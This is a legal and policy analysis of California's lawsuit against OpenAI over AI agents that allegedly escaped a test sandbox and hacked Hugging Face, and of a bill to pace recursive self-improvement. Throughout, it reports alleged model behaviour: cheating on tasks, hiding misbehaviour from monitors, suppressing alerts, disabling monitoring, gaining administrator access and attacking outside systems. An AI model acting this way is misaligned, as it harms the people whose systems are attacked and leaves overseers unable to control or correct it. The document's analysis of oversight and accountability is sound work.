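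The defendants are OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation and 100 unnamed "Does," placeholders commonly used in California that let a plaintiff add people or businesses later. Unlike Florida, Bonta has not named Sam Altman or any other executive as a defendant.

### Which safety statements the state calls deceptive

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. An attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money because of it, which helps when most of the people at risk have not been hurt.

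The California Attorney General objects to several assurances that OpenAI gave its users and the public:

- It had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products.
- It monitored its models robustly and ran experimental tests under strict control, with constant oversight.
- Its research environments, known as sandboxes, were secure enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage.

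Bonta also alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the safety plan at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. He contrasts these assurances with models that cheat on tasks, hide their misbehavior from monitors and attack other companies (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Some of the statements are easier to attack than others. OpenAI can defend "appropriate safeguards" as an opinion, since people disagree about what is appropriate. But the claim of constant oversight is factual, and an investigator can check it against monitoring logs and staff schedules. OpenAI could point to the alert its monitoring tool raised in June. However, staff let the test continue, and a promise of strict control surely implies that somebody will act on a warning.

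Some of the state's evidence dates from after the hack. Boone reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later the company published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures don't prove that OpenAI knew its earlier assurances were false when it made them. They are much more useful for showing that the danger continues, which the state must do to get an order about future tests.

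OpenAI might also argue that its statements about research were part of a public debate, not advertising for ChatGPT. The California Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which a consumer sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations, directed at potential customers, could count as commercial speech, even though the factories were a matter of public debate. As with shoes, people may choose a chatbot partly because they trust the company that makes it. Bonta could therefore cite *Kasky* in response to the objection that OpenAI never sold the experimental models. The case would be less useful to him for statements meant mainly for researchers or legislators.

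The state can also try to prove that the testing was unfair, whatever OpenAI told people about it. California courts have used different standards for unfairness, one of which weighs the harm of a practice against its usefulness. OpenAI would have a serious argument that tests of hacking skill are useful. Bonta's best answer is that OpenAI could have learned the same things in a better sandbox. He only has to show that the company ran the tests with too little protection for everyone else, even if they were useful.

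### Why the state calls the attack foreseeable

Bonta rejects the popular description of the hack as a case of AI gone rogue. He calls that "science fiction fantasies" and says the attack was "entirely foreseeable." His argument has four parts:

1. OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
2. It knew that these models could find new security flaws, behave unpredictably and deceive people in order to finish a task.
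3. It deliberately removed or left out the safeguards that it puts on public models.
4. It ran the models in an environment with exploitable flaws and missed signs, over several weeks, that agents had got out.

This account puts the responsibility on people. A model cannot be a defendant, and OpenAI would benefit if a judge saw the hack as an unprecedented act by a machine. If the judge instead sees a company running a dangerous operation with weak safeguards, the novelty of AI matters much less. Bonta makes this comparison when he says OpenAI must act safely "like any business."

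The claim is still hard to prove. Knowing that AI can hack is different from knowing that this sandbox would fail, and the models entered Hugging Face partly through a previously unknown vulnerability. The June alert is probably better evidence than the decade of warnings, because it concerned these models in this test. Discovery could show whether engineers had reported the sandbox's flaws and who decided to go ahead.

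The two sides also differ on how OpenAI learned about the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's published account, the company noticed the suspicious activity itself and then contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring either missed the attack entirely or detected it much too late, depending on which account is right.

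### More than 80 losses of control

The most important new fact in the complaint is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. According to a headline in the Beijing Daily, 北京日报's *失控80多次只公开披露27起，OpenAI被加州总检察长告了！* (2026), OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. That would leave at least 53 not publicly disclosed.

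Some coverage exaggerates the secrecy. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes at least 80 incidents as undisclosed but counts among them the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI announced in July. Mills also reports that some incidents involved access to personally identifiable information. If that included Californians' data, Bonta could point to identifiable victims as well as a general danger.

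The number doesn't show how serious the other incidents were. An escape could be anything from hundreds of agents attacking a company to a single agent opening a web page it wasn't supposed to open. OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep some cases private, such as protecting an organization that had not yet repaired its systems, but that would be a poor reason to withhold the details from state investigators. Bonta says that the few dozen redacted messages OpenAI gave him describe only selected incidents, and he wants "the full universe of incidents known to the company."

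The complaint describes some of the other incidents in general terms. OpenAI's agents allegedly attacked databases of widely used computer code, informational websites, and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. They also allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. This would especially worry safety researchers, because an agent with that access might be able to interfere with the tools that monitor it.

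Even with a poor response to its subpoena, the state obtained and published a figure that outsiders lacked. California's SB 53 would not have produced it, since most of these incidents presumably fell below its reporting threshold, as the hack did. Researchers could learn more from descriptions of the incidents than from the total, but those descriptions may stay confidential even if Bonta obtains them in discovery.

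### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had responded to the hack by publishing detailed technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards, and creating a framework to identify when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

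Bonta's lawsuit names only OpenAI, but he said on September 30 that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). OpenAI also had the most serious known attack and, by its own count, more than 80 incidents. An office with limited staff can reasonably start with the strongest case. If Bonta never acts on similar conduct by other developers, the complaint about unequal treatment will become much more convincing.

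The reply could backfire as a legal defense. If every major laboratory knew that its models might escape, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. It would do better to argue that its precautions matched the best practice of the time. That argument has some support, since METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But a court can find that a whole industry has been careless, and common practice does not excuse a company's false statement about its own safeguards.

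### Why Bonta did not sue under SB 53

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, and the introduction mentions neither SB 53 nor the 2025 restructuring agreement. Bonta's office has not publicly explained the choice, but the limits of SB 53 offer several likely reasons.

SB 53 has no clause allowing a judge to order safer testing, and its reporting duty does not clearly cover the hack. Bonta's monitoring claim also relies on the older Preparedness Framework, not the vaguer document that OpenAI designated under SB 53 in May. He can treat the Preparedness Framework as a public promise under the Unfair Competition Law even if SB 53 does not make it binding.

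SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would fit the facts better than the older law, but it would leave OpenAI two arguments that the older law avoids. OpenAI could reply that its assurances were about ordinary security, or that it made them reasonably and in good faith, which is a defense under SB 53.

Bonta could still add a claim based on SB 53, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. If discovery shows that OpenAI broke its designated framework or hid a reportable incident, he could ask to amend the complaint. Until he or a successor brings such a claim, no court will have interpreted SB 53's main duties.

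The restructuring agreement would have been a weak basis for this case because it sets no penalties and mostly concerns how OpenAI is governed. A ruling based on it would also have been about one company's contract, while a ruling on general law could affect every developer that does business in California.

### What the penalties could come to

Bonta seeks up to $2,500 for each violation from each of the two defendants, or $5,000 per violation in total. The state would need 200 violations by both defendants to match SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. Whether it can reach a much larger sum depends on what a judge counts as a violation.

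The statute leaves that to the courts. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court reviewed a penalty for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial judge had counted 275,195 violations of two consumer laws and imposed $1,250 for each, about $344 million in total. The appeals court accepted the general approach of counting the deceptive communications the company had circulated. But it cut the penalty by nearly $42 million, to about $302 million, because the state had not proved what sales representatives said in conversations.

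This approach favors basing the count on how widely OpenAI spread its safety claims rather than on how often its agents escaped. The table shows the maximum for both defendants together, using invented numbers of statements and readers to show the range.

| What the judge counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $400,000 |
| Losses of control not publicly disclosed | 53 | $265,000 |
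| Separate misleading statements | 30 | $150,000 |
| Recorded attacker actions against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| People who read a misleading statement | 1 million | $5 billion |

The same 80 losses of control could cost $80 million under SB 53 if each involved a separate violation, and 30 misleading statements could cost $30 million. SB 53 therefore carries higher penalties than the Unfair Competition Law unless a judge counts something much more numerous than incidents or statements, such as readers.

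Counting each attacker action as a violation seems unlikely to succeed, because Bonta objects to the careless testing as a business practice, and a single test produced thousands of actions. Counting each reader has more support, because California's Supreme Court linked the number of violations to the number of people a company had misled in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales. But Jayhill's sellers spoke to each customer in person, whereas the state would have to estimate how many Californians saw each statement. Far fewer people read a technical safety document than use ChatGPT.

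Judges can also calculate penalties by the day. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), an appeals court upheld daily penalties totaling about $6.8 million for misleading price comparisons on a shopping website. If OpenAI's assurances misled the public every day for a year, the maximum under this method would be about $1.8 million for both defendants. This may be more realistic than the $5 billion in the table, since OpenAI published many of its assurances online and left them there.

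A judge must weigh how serious and persistent the conduct was, whether it was willful, and how much the defendant can afford. A very large total penalty might also violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. In a 2005 tobacco case, California's Supreme Court included the penalties in similar statutes among the factors for deciding whether a fine is excessive. OpenAI could cite SB 53's $1 million ceiling as evidence that the legislature did not intend penalties in the billions for misleading statements about AI safety.

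Fining both defendants equally would also take half the money from the Foundation, a charity whose assets Bonta is supposed to protect. He has a good reason to include the Foundation in the suit, because its safety committee can halt a release and a court order binding the Foundation could affect how the committee works. But he could seek that order without asking the charity to pay as much as the company.

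### What a judge could order

The penalties are unlikely to change OpenAI's behavior unless the judge counts each reader as a separate violation. Florida values the company at more than $850 billion, so even $88 million is only about 0.01% of its value, and a few weeks' lead over a competitor could easily be worth more. A court order would impose a duty that OpenAI could not settle by paying a fine. If OpenAI disobeyed, a judge could hold it in contempt, and each day of an intentional breach could bring a further civil penalty.

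Bonta wants an injunction and an abatement order to make OpenAI change how it works. Press accounts, including *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026), describe this request only in general terms. An order would need to be quite specific to protect the public. For example, it could require that an outside expert approve the sandbox before OpenAI tests a highly capable hacking model, that a person with the authority to stop the test be on duty, and that OpenAI report any escape to the state within days.

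Safety researchers could help Bonta's lawyers work out which protections would have stopped the July attack and which would only slow research. The judge could appoint an independent monitor to check compliance.

OpenAI will probably argue that it has already fixed the problem. On the day of the lawsuit, it announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, according to Mills. It had also agreed to more internal oversight and independent audits in a nonbinding framework with the White House. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said developers would have to make those commitments more specific. Courts generally use injunctions to prevent future wrongdoing, so a judge who believes the danger has passed may decline to issue one.

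Bonta could reasonably respond that a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes expensive, and that evaluators who watch pre-release tests may miss models OpenAI never intends to release, such as the prototype behind the July attack. An order could make the new arrangement mandatory and extend it to these internal models, probably at little extra cost if OpenAI means to keep its promises.

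Disgorgement, the surrender of profits from the unlawful conduct, would be harder to apply. OpenAI did not sell the prototype, so the state would have to work out how much the company made or saved by testing carelessly. If cheaper or faster tests helped a later product reach the market sooner, the benefit could be very large but difficult to prove.

A full trial could take years, so an early order may matter more for safety than the final judgment. Bonta has not announced a request for one, but California law would give him some help if he made one. *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a state Supreme Court case about a hazardous waste site, applies when a law expressly lets a government ask for an injunction. If the government shows that it will probably win, judges presume that the public interest outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it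 would suffer grave or irreparable harm. OpenAI would argue that a halt to testing would cause such harm, so Bonta would have a better chance with an order requiring closer supervision.

### Can a risk be a public nuisance?

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include things that injure health or interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing meets this standard because it endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

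His most helpful precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), the California lead-paint decision. Ten cities and counties had sued three companies because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. The appeals court upheld the companies' liability for homes built before 1951 because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay into a fund to remove the hazard, and the case later settled for $305 million.

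ConAgra helps Bonta in several ways. The court treated housing as an essential community resource, like water or electricity, even though families own or rent each home. Bonta can argue the same about the shared code and computer networks on which hospitals and banks rely. The court also explained that abatement removes a hazard to prevent future harm, so the fund could pay for work in a home where no child had yet been poisoned. OpenAI also has much more control over its models than the paint companies had over paint on other people's walls.

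But lead paint was a proven danger. Doctors knew how it poisoned children, and many children had already been poisoned, whereas nobody knows how often an escaped AI agent causes serious injury. The companies' actual knowledge also mattered in ConAgra, so Bonta may have to prove that OpenAI knew its tests endangered the public, not just that it should have known. That makes the June alert and any internal warnings central to this claim too. The lead-paint case also took 19 years from the first complaint to the settlement, which would be far too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

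Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a much narrower view of nuisance law in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). It reversed a $465 million judgment that the state had won over the company's marketing of opioid painkillers, holding that Oklahoma's nuisance law did not cover the manufacture, marketing and sale of lawful products. The majority's main reasons were that the sales had not violated a right shared by the whole public, that the company did not control the drugs after selling them, and that a manufacturer could otherwise face liability forever. The majority was also reluctant to let judges make policy it thought belonged to legislators.

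The Oklahoma ruling does not bind a California judge, and two of its three reasons fit OpenAI poorly. The company was running the models on its own systems when they escaped, and it can limit its future liability by containing its tests. The hack looks more like a leak from a factory than an injury from a product it sold. The remaining reason is a better defense, because OpenAI can argue that breaking into Hugging Face violated one company's rights and that many private break-ins do not together create a public right to secure computers. The Oklahoma court's concern about policymaking also applies, since California's governor had proposed baseline safety standards to the legislature and a judge might prefer to wait for them.

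Other courts may have to answer the same question. Florida's nuisance claim mostly concerns a chatbot people use, so it resembles the opioid case more closely than Bonta's claim does. If Florida loses, a claim about internal testing could still succeed.

The hardest part of Bonta's claim is that most of the harm he describes has not happened. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), property owners feared an explosion at fuel tanks near an airport, and a California appeals court held that fear of future injury alone could not support a private nuisance claim. An attorney general suing over a public nuisance is in a different position, but a judge might be similarly reluctant to ban an activity because of harm it could cause.

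Courts have sometimes acted against a hazard before it caused a disaster. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous waste site and remove the waste. The site was above an abandoned mine, and experts warned that the ground could sink and release the chemicals. The court reasoned that the dangerous condition already existed, even though the damage was still in the future, and found that substantial harm was highly probable.

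Bonta's claim looks strongest when presented this way. OpenAI has already lost control more than 80 times, and its agents have already entered other people's systems, so the state can point to past events as well as feared ones. He can ask a judge to stop the escapes without proving that one will eventually kill people. To win, he will need to show that escapes are likely to continue and that they threaten a considerable number of people with substantial harm. The incident details that OpenAI has withheld are the best evidence on both points, for either side. If most of the incidents were trivial, the company has a strong reason to release those details.

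The same reasoning limits what Bonta can obtain. He quotes OpenAI employees who fear a catastrophe and mentions the race toward recursive self-improvement. These passages explain why he thinks the case is urgent, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how probable such a catastrophe is, and courts have usually wanted more than a serious possibility. A judge who accepts the nuisance claim would have good grounds to require secure testing and much weaker grounds to stop OpenAI from building more capable models. Secure testing would still be valuable to people worried about catastrophic risk, because an AI system that nobody can contain in a test will be even harder to control when it is more capable.

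### The case in early December 2026

Bonta wrote about the lawsuit again in his November 22 newsletter, saying that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" and put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Neither side has announced a further filing since then. A defendant in a California civil case normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, so OpenAI may not respond until mid-December or later.

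OpenAI could begin with a demurrer, a request to dismiss claims that would fail even if every alleged fact were true. The judge is more likely to dismiss the nuisance claim, because it would require extending an old doctrine to a new kind of danger. The deception claim relies on more settled law and could probably proceed alone. Bonta could then still seek the internal records and an injunction, but the injunction might focus on what OpenAI tells the public about its tests, with less power over how it runs them.

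## The Keeping Human Control of AI Act: an attorney general and safety groups sponsor a bill together

Three weeks after suing OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta backed a bill to limit how fast the largest AI companies can use AI to build better AI. State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 7, 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. Focal News reports that Bonta is sponsoring it with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Bonta's lawsuit is about models that have already escaped from tests, while the bill mainly concerns recursive self-improvement, which is not known to have harmed anyone so far but could make later models much harder to control.

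### What a sponsor does

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. Californians call that member the author and use "sponsor" for the outside group or official who wants the bill passed. A sponsor often proposes the idea, helps draft the text and looks for a legislator to introduce it. Once the author introduces the bill, the sponsor gathers supporters, testifies in committee and advises on amendments. Legislative staff list sponsors under the heading "source," as they did for SB 53.

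Sponsors cannot vote on a bill and may have to accept changes others want. While SB 53 awaited the governor's decision, Encode said his office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

Bonta has sponsored technology bills before, including California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds for children and its 2025 law requiring social media warning labels. The subject of this bill, however, is unusual for him.

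### Monthly reports on computing power

Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, without naming them. A rule based on speed could cover a well-funded lab that sells nothing, which SB 53's penalties don't cover. But the legislature would have to define "fastest," and the sixth lab would be exempt from the limits until it overtook one of the five.

Each covered lab would publish a monthly report on its most advanced models, showing how much computing power it used for safety work and how much for advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. Becker said the cost of this was still being determined.

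The reports could help attorneys general even without any limits. Florida relies heavily on journalists' reporting for its claim that OpenAI broke a pledge to devote computing power to safety. If the bill were law and a lab broke a similar promise, its next reports would show the shortfall and an outside evaluator would confirm it. An attorney general in any state could then use the figures in a deception case.

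Evaluators should be able to measure the total fairly well, because companies record which jobs run on which chips. Deciding what each job was for will be harder. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and a lab would be tempted to count all of that work as safety. The evaluators would need common definitions and the right to inspect a sample of jobs themselves.

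### How the cap would work at an invented lab

The bill would cap the share of computing power that a lab devotes to recursive self-improvement. Suppose a lab called Northfield has 100,000 AI chips and uses 25,000 of them to run AI systems that design and test its next model with little human help. That is 25% of its computing power. If the cap is 15%, Northfield must move 10,000 of those chips to other work, such as safety or research led by people.

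Because the cap limits the share of a lab's chips used for recursive self-improvement, the number allowed grows with the lab's total. If Northfield doubles its chips to 200,000, the same 15% cap allows it 30,000, which is more than it used before the cap. The state would have to halve the cap to 7.5% to keep the number at 15,000. Better algorithms cause a similar problem, because they let a lab make more progress with the same chips. These problems are a good reason for the bill to require the Office of Emergency Services to review the cap every quarter.

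The effect also depends on whether the percentage applies to all computing power or only to research computing. If it applies to all computing power, Northfield's 40,000 customer-serving chips raise its allowance for self-improvement to 15,000 chips. A rival with the same 60,000 research chips but no customers could use only 9,000. If the cap were based on research computing alone, each lab could use 9,000.

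The bill would also make labs wait before using a new model internally to train others. Suppose automated research lets Northfield produce a new generation of models every 30 days. With a 60-day wait after each one, a cycle would take 90 days, and Northfield would produce about four generations a year instead of 12. Its staff and outside testers would have two months to examine each model before it was used to train the next. The wait would cover models a lab never releases, like the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

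### Standing limits or emergency powers

Accounts of the bill differ on when the limits would apply. The first Focal News article describes a cap and a waiting period that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust each quarter, which suggests that both would always be in force. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes an office that could intervene only after findings that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The state might first work with companies on alternatives. If those failed, the office could limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate it, delay the internal use of new models, or make labs spend a minimum share of their computing power on reducing risk.

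Standing limits would protect the public better if self-improvement turned out to be sudden. With emergency powers, the state would have to gather evidence of a dangerous acceleration, and perhaps defend its finding in court, while the lab carried on. But emergency powers would be easier to get through the legislature, since they would place little burden on companies until there was a documented problem. Monthly reports would make these powers more workable because the state would learn of a rapid change within weeks.

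In either version, the Office of Emergency Services, best known for handling earthquakes and wildfires, would make some very technical decisions. It already receives incident reports and risk summaries under SB 53, but it would still need specialists who could tell a lab's ordinary programming from research its models were running largely by themselves.

### Who would enforce the limits

It is not yet clear who would take a lab to court for exceeding the cap or what the penalty would be. The attorney general is the obvious candidate, since only that office can seek penalties under SB 53. Even if the final bill named no enforcer, Bonta or a successor could probably treat a violation as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

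SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low for this purpose. Suppose Northfield ignored the cap and kept the extra 10,000 chips on recursive self-improvement. At $2 an hour per chip, the extra computing would be worth about $14 million a month, and the lead over competitors might be worth far more. A penalty of $1 million a day, like the one in the federal FRONTIER Act, would total about $30 million a month. A court order to stop would be better still, because no lab could simply pay the penalty and continue.

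### What companies and other politicians think

Several companies have expressed the worry behind the bill, though they may not support it. Focal News reports that Anthropic has warned of recursive self-improvement that could lead to humans losing control of AI. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reports that Anthropic also told Governor Gavin Newsom in October that courts should have the authority to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

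More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement, Pacing the Frontier. According to a press release from Representative Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. A chief executive could sincerely want such an effort and still oppose a California cap on five labs, because it would leave foreign competitors and smaller American ones free to continue. But the bill would also bind OpenAI's main rivals, which partly answers the company's complaint that Bonta's lawsuit singles it out.

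Business groups such as the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53, which only required companies to publish and follow their own plans. They will probably fight a cap harder. Critics can fairly say that nobody has shown which percentage is safe, and that a poorly written definition could cover useful research, including safety research done by AI systems.

The cap could also face a constitutional challenge, because a lab based in California may train its models in another state. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers in other states raise pigs, but those rules applied to pork sold in California. An internal training run in Texas involves no sale in California. California could answer that it is regulating the decisions of a company based in the state, but the company might then move.

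The federal FRONTIER Act could also weaken the bill, because its preemption clause would probably remove the monthly reports and the evaluators. The clause doesn't mention caps on computing power, so the bill's cap might survive, but the state would find it very hard to enforce without verified figures.

The politics in Sacramento look more favorable. At an October hearing on SB 53, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of AI bills as soon as the new session began. Newsom's recommendations in November included a cap on recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the recommendations a starting point and pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Becerra said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety."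 As attorney general, he obtained the settlement with the health app Glow before any breach occurred, so he has some experience of acting on a risk alone.

### Other bills on self-improving AI

The Information's *California Lawmakers to Unveil Pacing Bills; NSA May Restrict Cryptography Research* describes Becker's proposal as the legislature's main bill for slowing AI development. State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, has a separate package. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that it includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

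Representative Ro Khanna plans a federal bill with almost the same name as Becker's, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*. The bill, backed by criminal penalties, would prohibit self-improving AI until the federal government has put safeguards in place.

| Proposal | Level | What it would do about self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (Becker) | California | Limit its share of computing power and delay the use of new models to train others |
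| Moratorium bill (McNerney) | California | Pause its development temporarily |
| Oversight bill (McNerney) | California | Require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Federal | Ban it until federal safeguards exist |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Whitesides and Harrigan) | Federal | Track it through the government's standards institute |

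McNerney's moratorium would be simpler to enforce than a cap in one respect, because evaluators would not have to calculate a percentage. They would still have to decide what counts as self-improvement, and that decision would matter more if any amount were illegal. Companies could accept Becker's bill as a compromise to avoid a moratorium, but legislators could equally trade it away for weaker requirements for reports and audits.

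### How the groups and the attorney general came together

It is not public who approached whom about the bill, but Encode and the Secure AI Project had spent nearly two years trying to give Bonta's office a role in frontier safety. They sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action. An early version would have let the attorney general enforce the law and update its definition of a large developer, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law kept the enforcement role but left changes to the definition to the legislature. Becker and McNerney voted for SB 53 when it first passed the Senate, 37 to 0, in May 2025.

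Encode had also dealt with Bonta over OpenAI's restructuring, when some of its staff signed the April 2025 open letter. Encode's general counsel later supported The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Secure AI Project's main link to Bonta's office was SB 53.

The groups' demands have grown since then. In 2025, Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, praised SB 53 in an Encode press release for the transparency it would bring. In November 2026 he urged Newsom and the legislature to put the governor's recommendations into law immediately. A few weeks later his organization was sponsoring limits on the research. Leonie Kessler, one of its policy directors, called Becker's bill one of the strongest AI safety measures in the country.

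Most likely, the safety groups supplied much of the bill's design, and Bonta joined because his investigation of OpenAI had convinced him that existing law was not enough. AI policy specialists discuss computing shares and delays between generations of models, but these ideas seldom appear in an attorney general's complaint. Newsom's experts may also have contributed the idea of a cap. The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

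### Other ways to help an attorney general

Bonta's office needs outside knowledge partly because the state has been slow to build its own. A 2025 bill, SB 69, would have created an artificial intelligence program under the attorney general. It passed the Senate but stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee that August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB69*. Safety groups can supply some of that knowledge by briefing staff, as Frazier has recommended. These briefings are usually private, so there may have been many more than the public record suggests.

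Experts can also produce independent research that any attorney general's office can use, and that research is easier to reuse in another state than a bill is. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher whose analysis of chat logs appears in Florida's complaint, now leads a safety research firm, Guidelight AI Standards. Focal News cites him in support of Becker's bill, on how using AI to train new models speeds up both the technology and its dangers. So a Republican attorney general has used his work in a lawsuit, and his views now support a bill that a Democratic attorney general sponsors.

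Some groups have given attorneys general a legal argument as well as a complaint. Examples include the 2025 letters on OpenAI's restructuring and The Midas Project's accusation under SB 53. The letters had more visible results, probably because Bonta and Jennings already had a decision to make about OpenAI when they received them.

Referring whistleblowers could be the most valuable help, because an employee may know about a problem that no outsider can see. A safety group can find the employee a lawyer and identify an office with the power to investigate. New York's attorney general has made this easier by inviting AI workers to use her whistleblower portal. Referrals are riskier in California because of the narrow protections Winshell described, so a group should check whether the employee is protected before suggesting a report. Becker's outside evaluators would reduce the need for employees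 to take that risk, because they would have regular access to the company's records.

### What the bill costs Bonta

Bonta risks little by sponsoring the bill. Sponsorship doesn't commit his office to bring a case, and he can blame the legislature if it removes the cap. The governor-elect and leading lawmakers were also already promising action when the bill was introduced. Becker's office describes the bill in reassuring terms in its announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* refers to "speed limits," which few voters would find frightening.

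But sponsoring this bill is riskier for Bonta than sending a letter to Congress. When he approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he counted keeping the company in California among his achievements. A cap on its research gives OpenAI a reason to leave, and four other labs a reason to oppose him. His request for new rules could also hurt him in court. OpenAI could ask why California needs a new law if the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law already let a judge control how it develops models. Bonta could reasonably answer that the lawsuit is about containing models during tests, while the bill is mostly about how quickly labs build new ones. A judge reluctant to make AI policy might still prefer to wait for the legislature.

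The bill is therefore better evidence of Bonta's commitment than a press release, but weaker evidence than the lawsuit, which has already committed his lawyers to a difficult case. The bill shows most clearly that his concern extends beyond the Hugging Face hack. The hack would have justified a bill about secure testing and incident reports, but Bonta sponsored one that also limits a kind of research because of what that research might lead to. He said California must act "with urgency and aggressiveness" and that he was "not holding [his] breath" for Congress. At the same event, he said his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53, though he announced no case under it.

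Bonta's conduct over the next year will show more about how serious he is about the danger. A committee normally cannot hear a California bill until the 31st day after its introduction, so the earliest likely hearing date is January 7, 2027. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, by which time labs could have trained several new generations of models. The legislature can make a law take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house. If Bonta is serious, he should ask for immediate effect, send his lawyers to defend the cap in committee, and oppose amendments that would leave only the reports.

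## What moved attorneys general to act, and what holds them to visible harm

Rob Bonta's bill is the latest of eight cases in which attorneys general could act on frontier AI. The table compares the eight cases as of early December 2026.

| Case | What set it off | Legal basis | Advocates' part | Result so far | Does it address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | A plan to end nonprofit control | Charity law | Petitioned and proposed specific terms | Binding safety terms | Directly, through company governance |
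| Frontier AI laws | Legislators and safety groups | SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois | Sponsored SB 53 | No public enforcement | Directly |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | A watchdog's complaint | SB 53 | Reported the alleged breach | No public action | Directly |
| Chatbot lawsuits | Deaths, delusions and harm to children | Mostly consumer protection law | Supplied some research | Nine states' suits are pending | Indirectly, until the October suits |
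| First response to the Hugging Face hack | The hack, then a fear that AI agents had entered banks | Consumer protection law, and criminal law in Arizona | None visible | Alabama apparently got some records, and Arizona has charged nobody | Directly |
| Appeal to Congress | The hack and the threat of preemption | None, since it was a request | None visible | No federal law | Directly |
| California's lawsuit | The hack | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | None visible | Pending | Directly |
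| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Concern about recursive self-improvement | Would create new law | Co-sponsored the bill | Introduced on December 7 | Directly |

### The four tests applied

No case clearly passes all four tests of an ally.

| Case | Acts on catastrophic risk | Obtains information outsiders lack | Changes conduct before harm | Persists without a victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | Yes | Possibly, in private meetings | Probably | Partly |
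| Frontier AI laws | Yes, if someone enforces them | In Illinois, once audits begin | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | No public sign | No public sign | No public sign | No public sign |
| Chatbot lawsuits | Partly | Not yet | Only on child safety | No |
| First response to the hack | Yes | Some | Unclear | No |
| Appeal to Congress | Yes | No | No | Partly |
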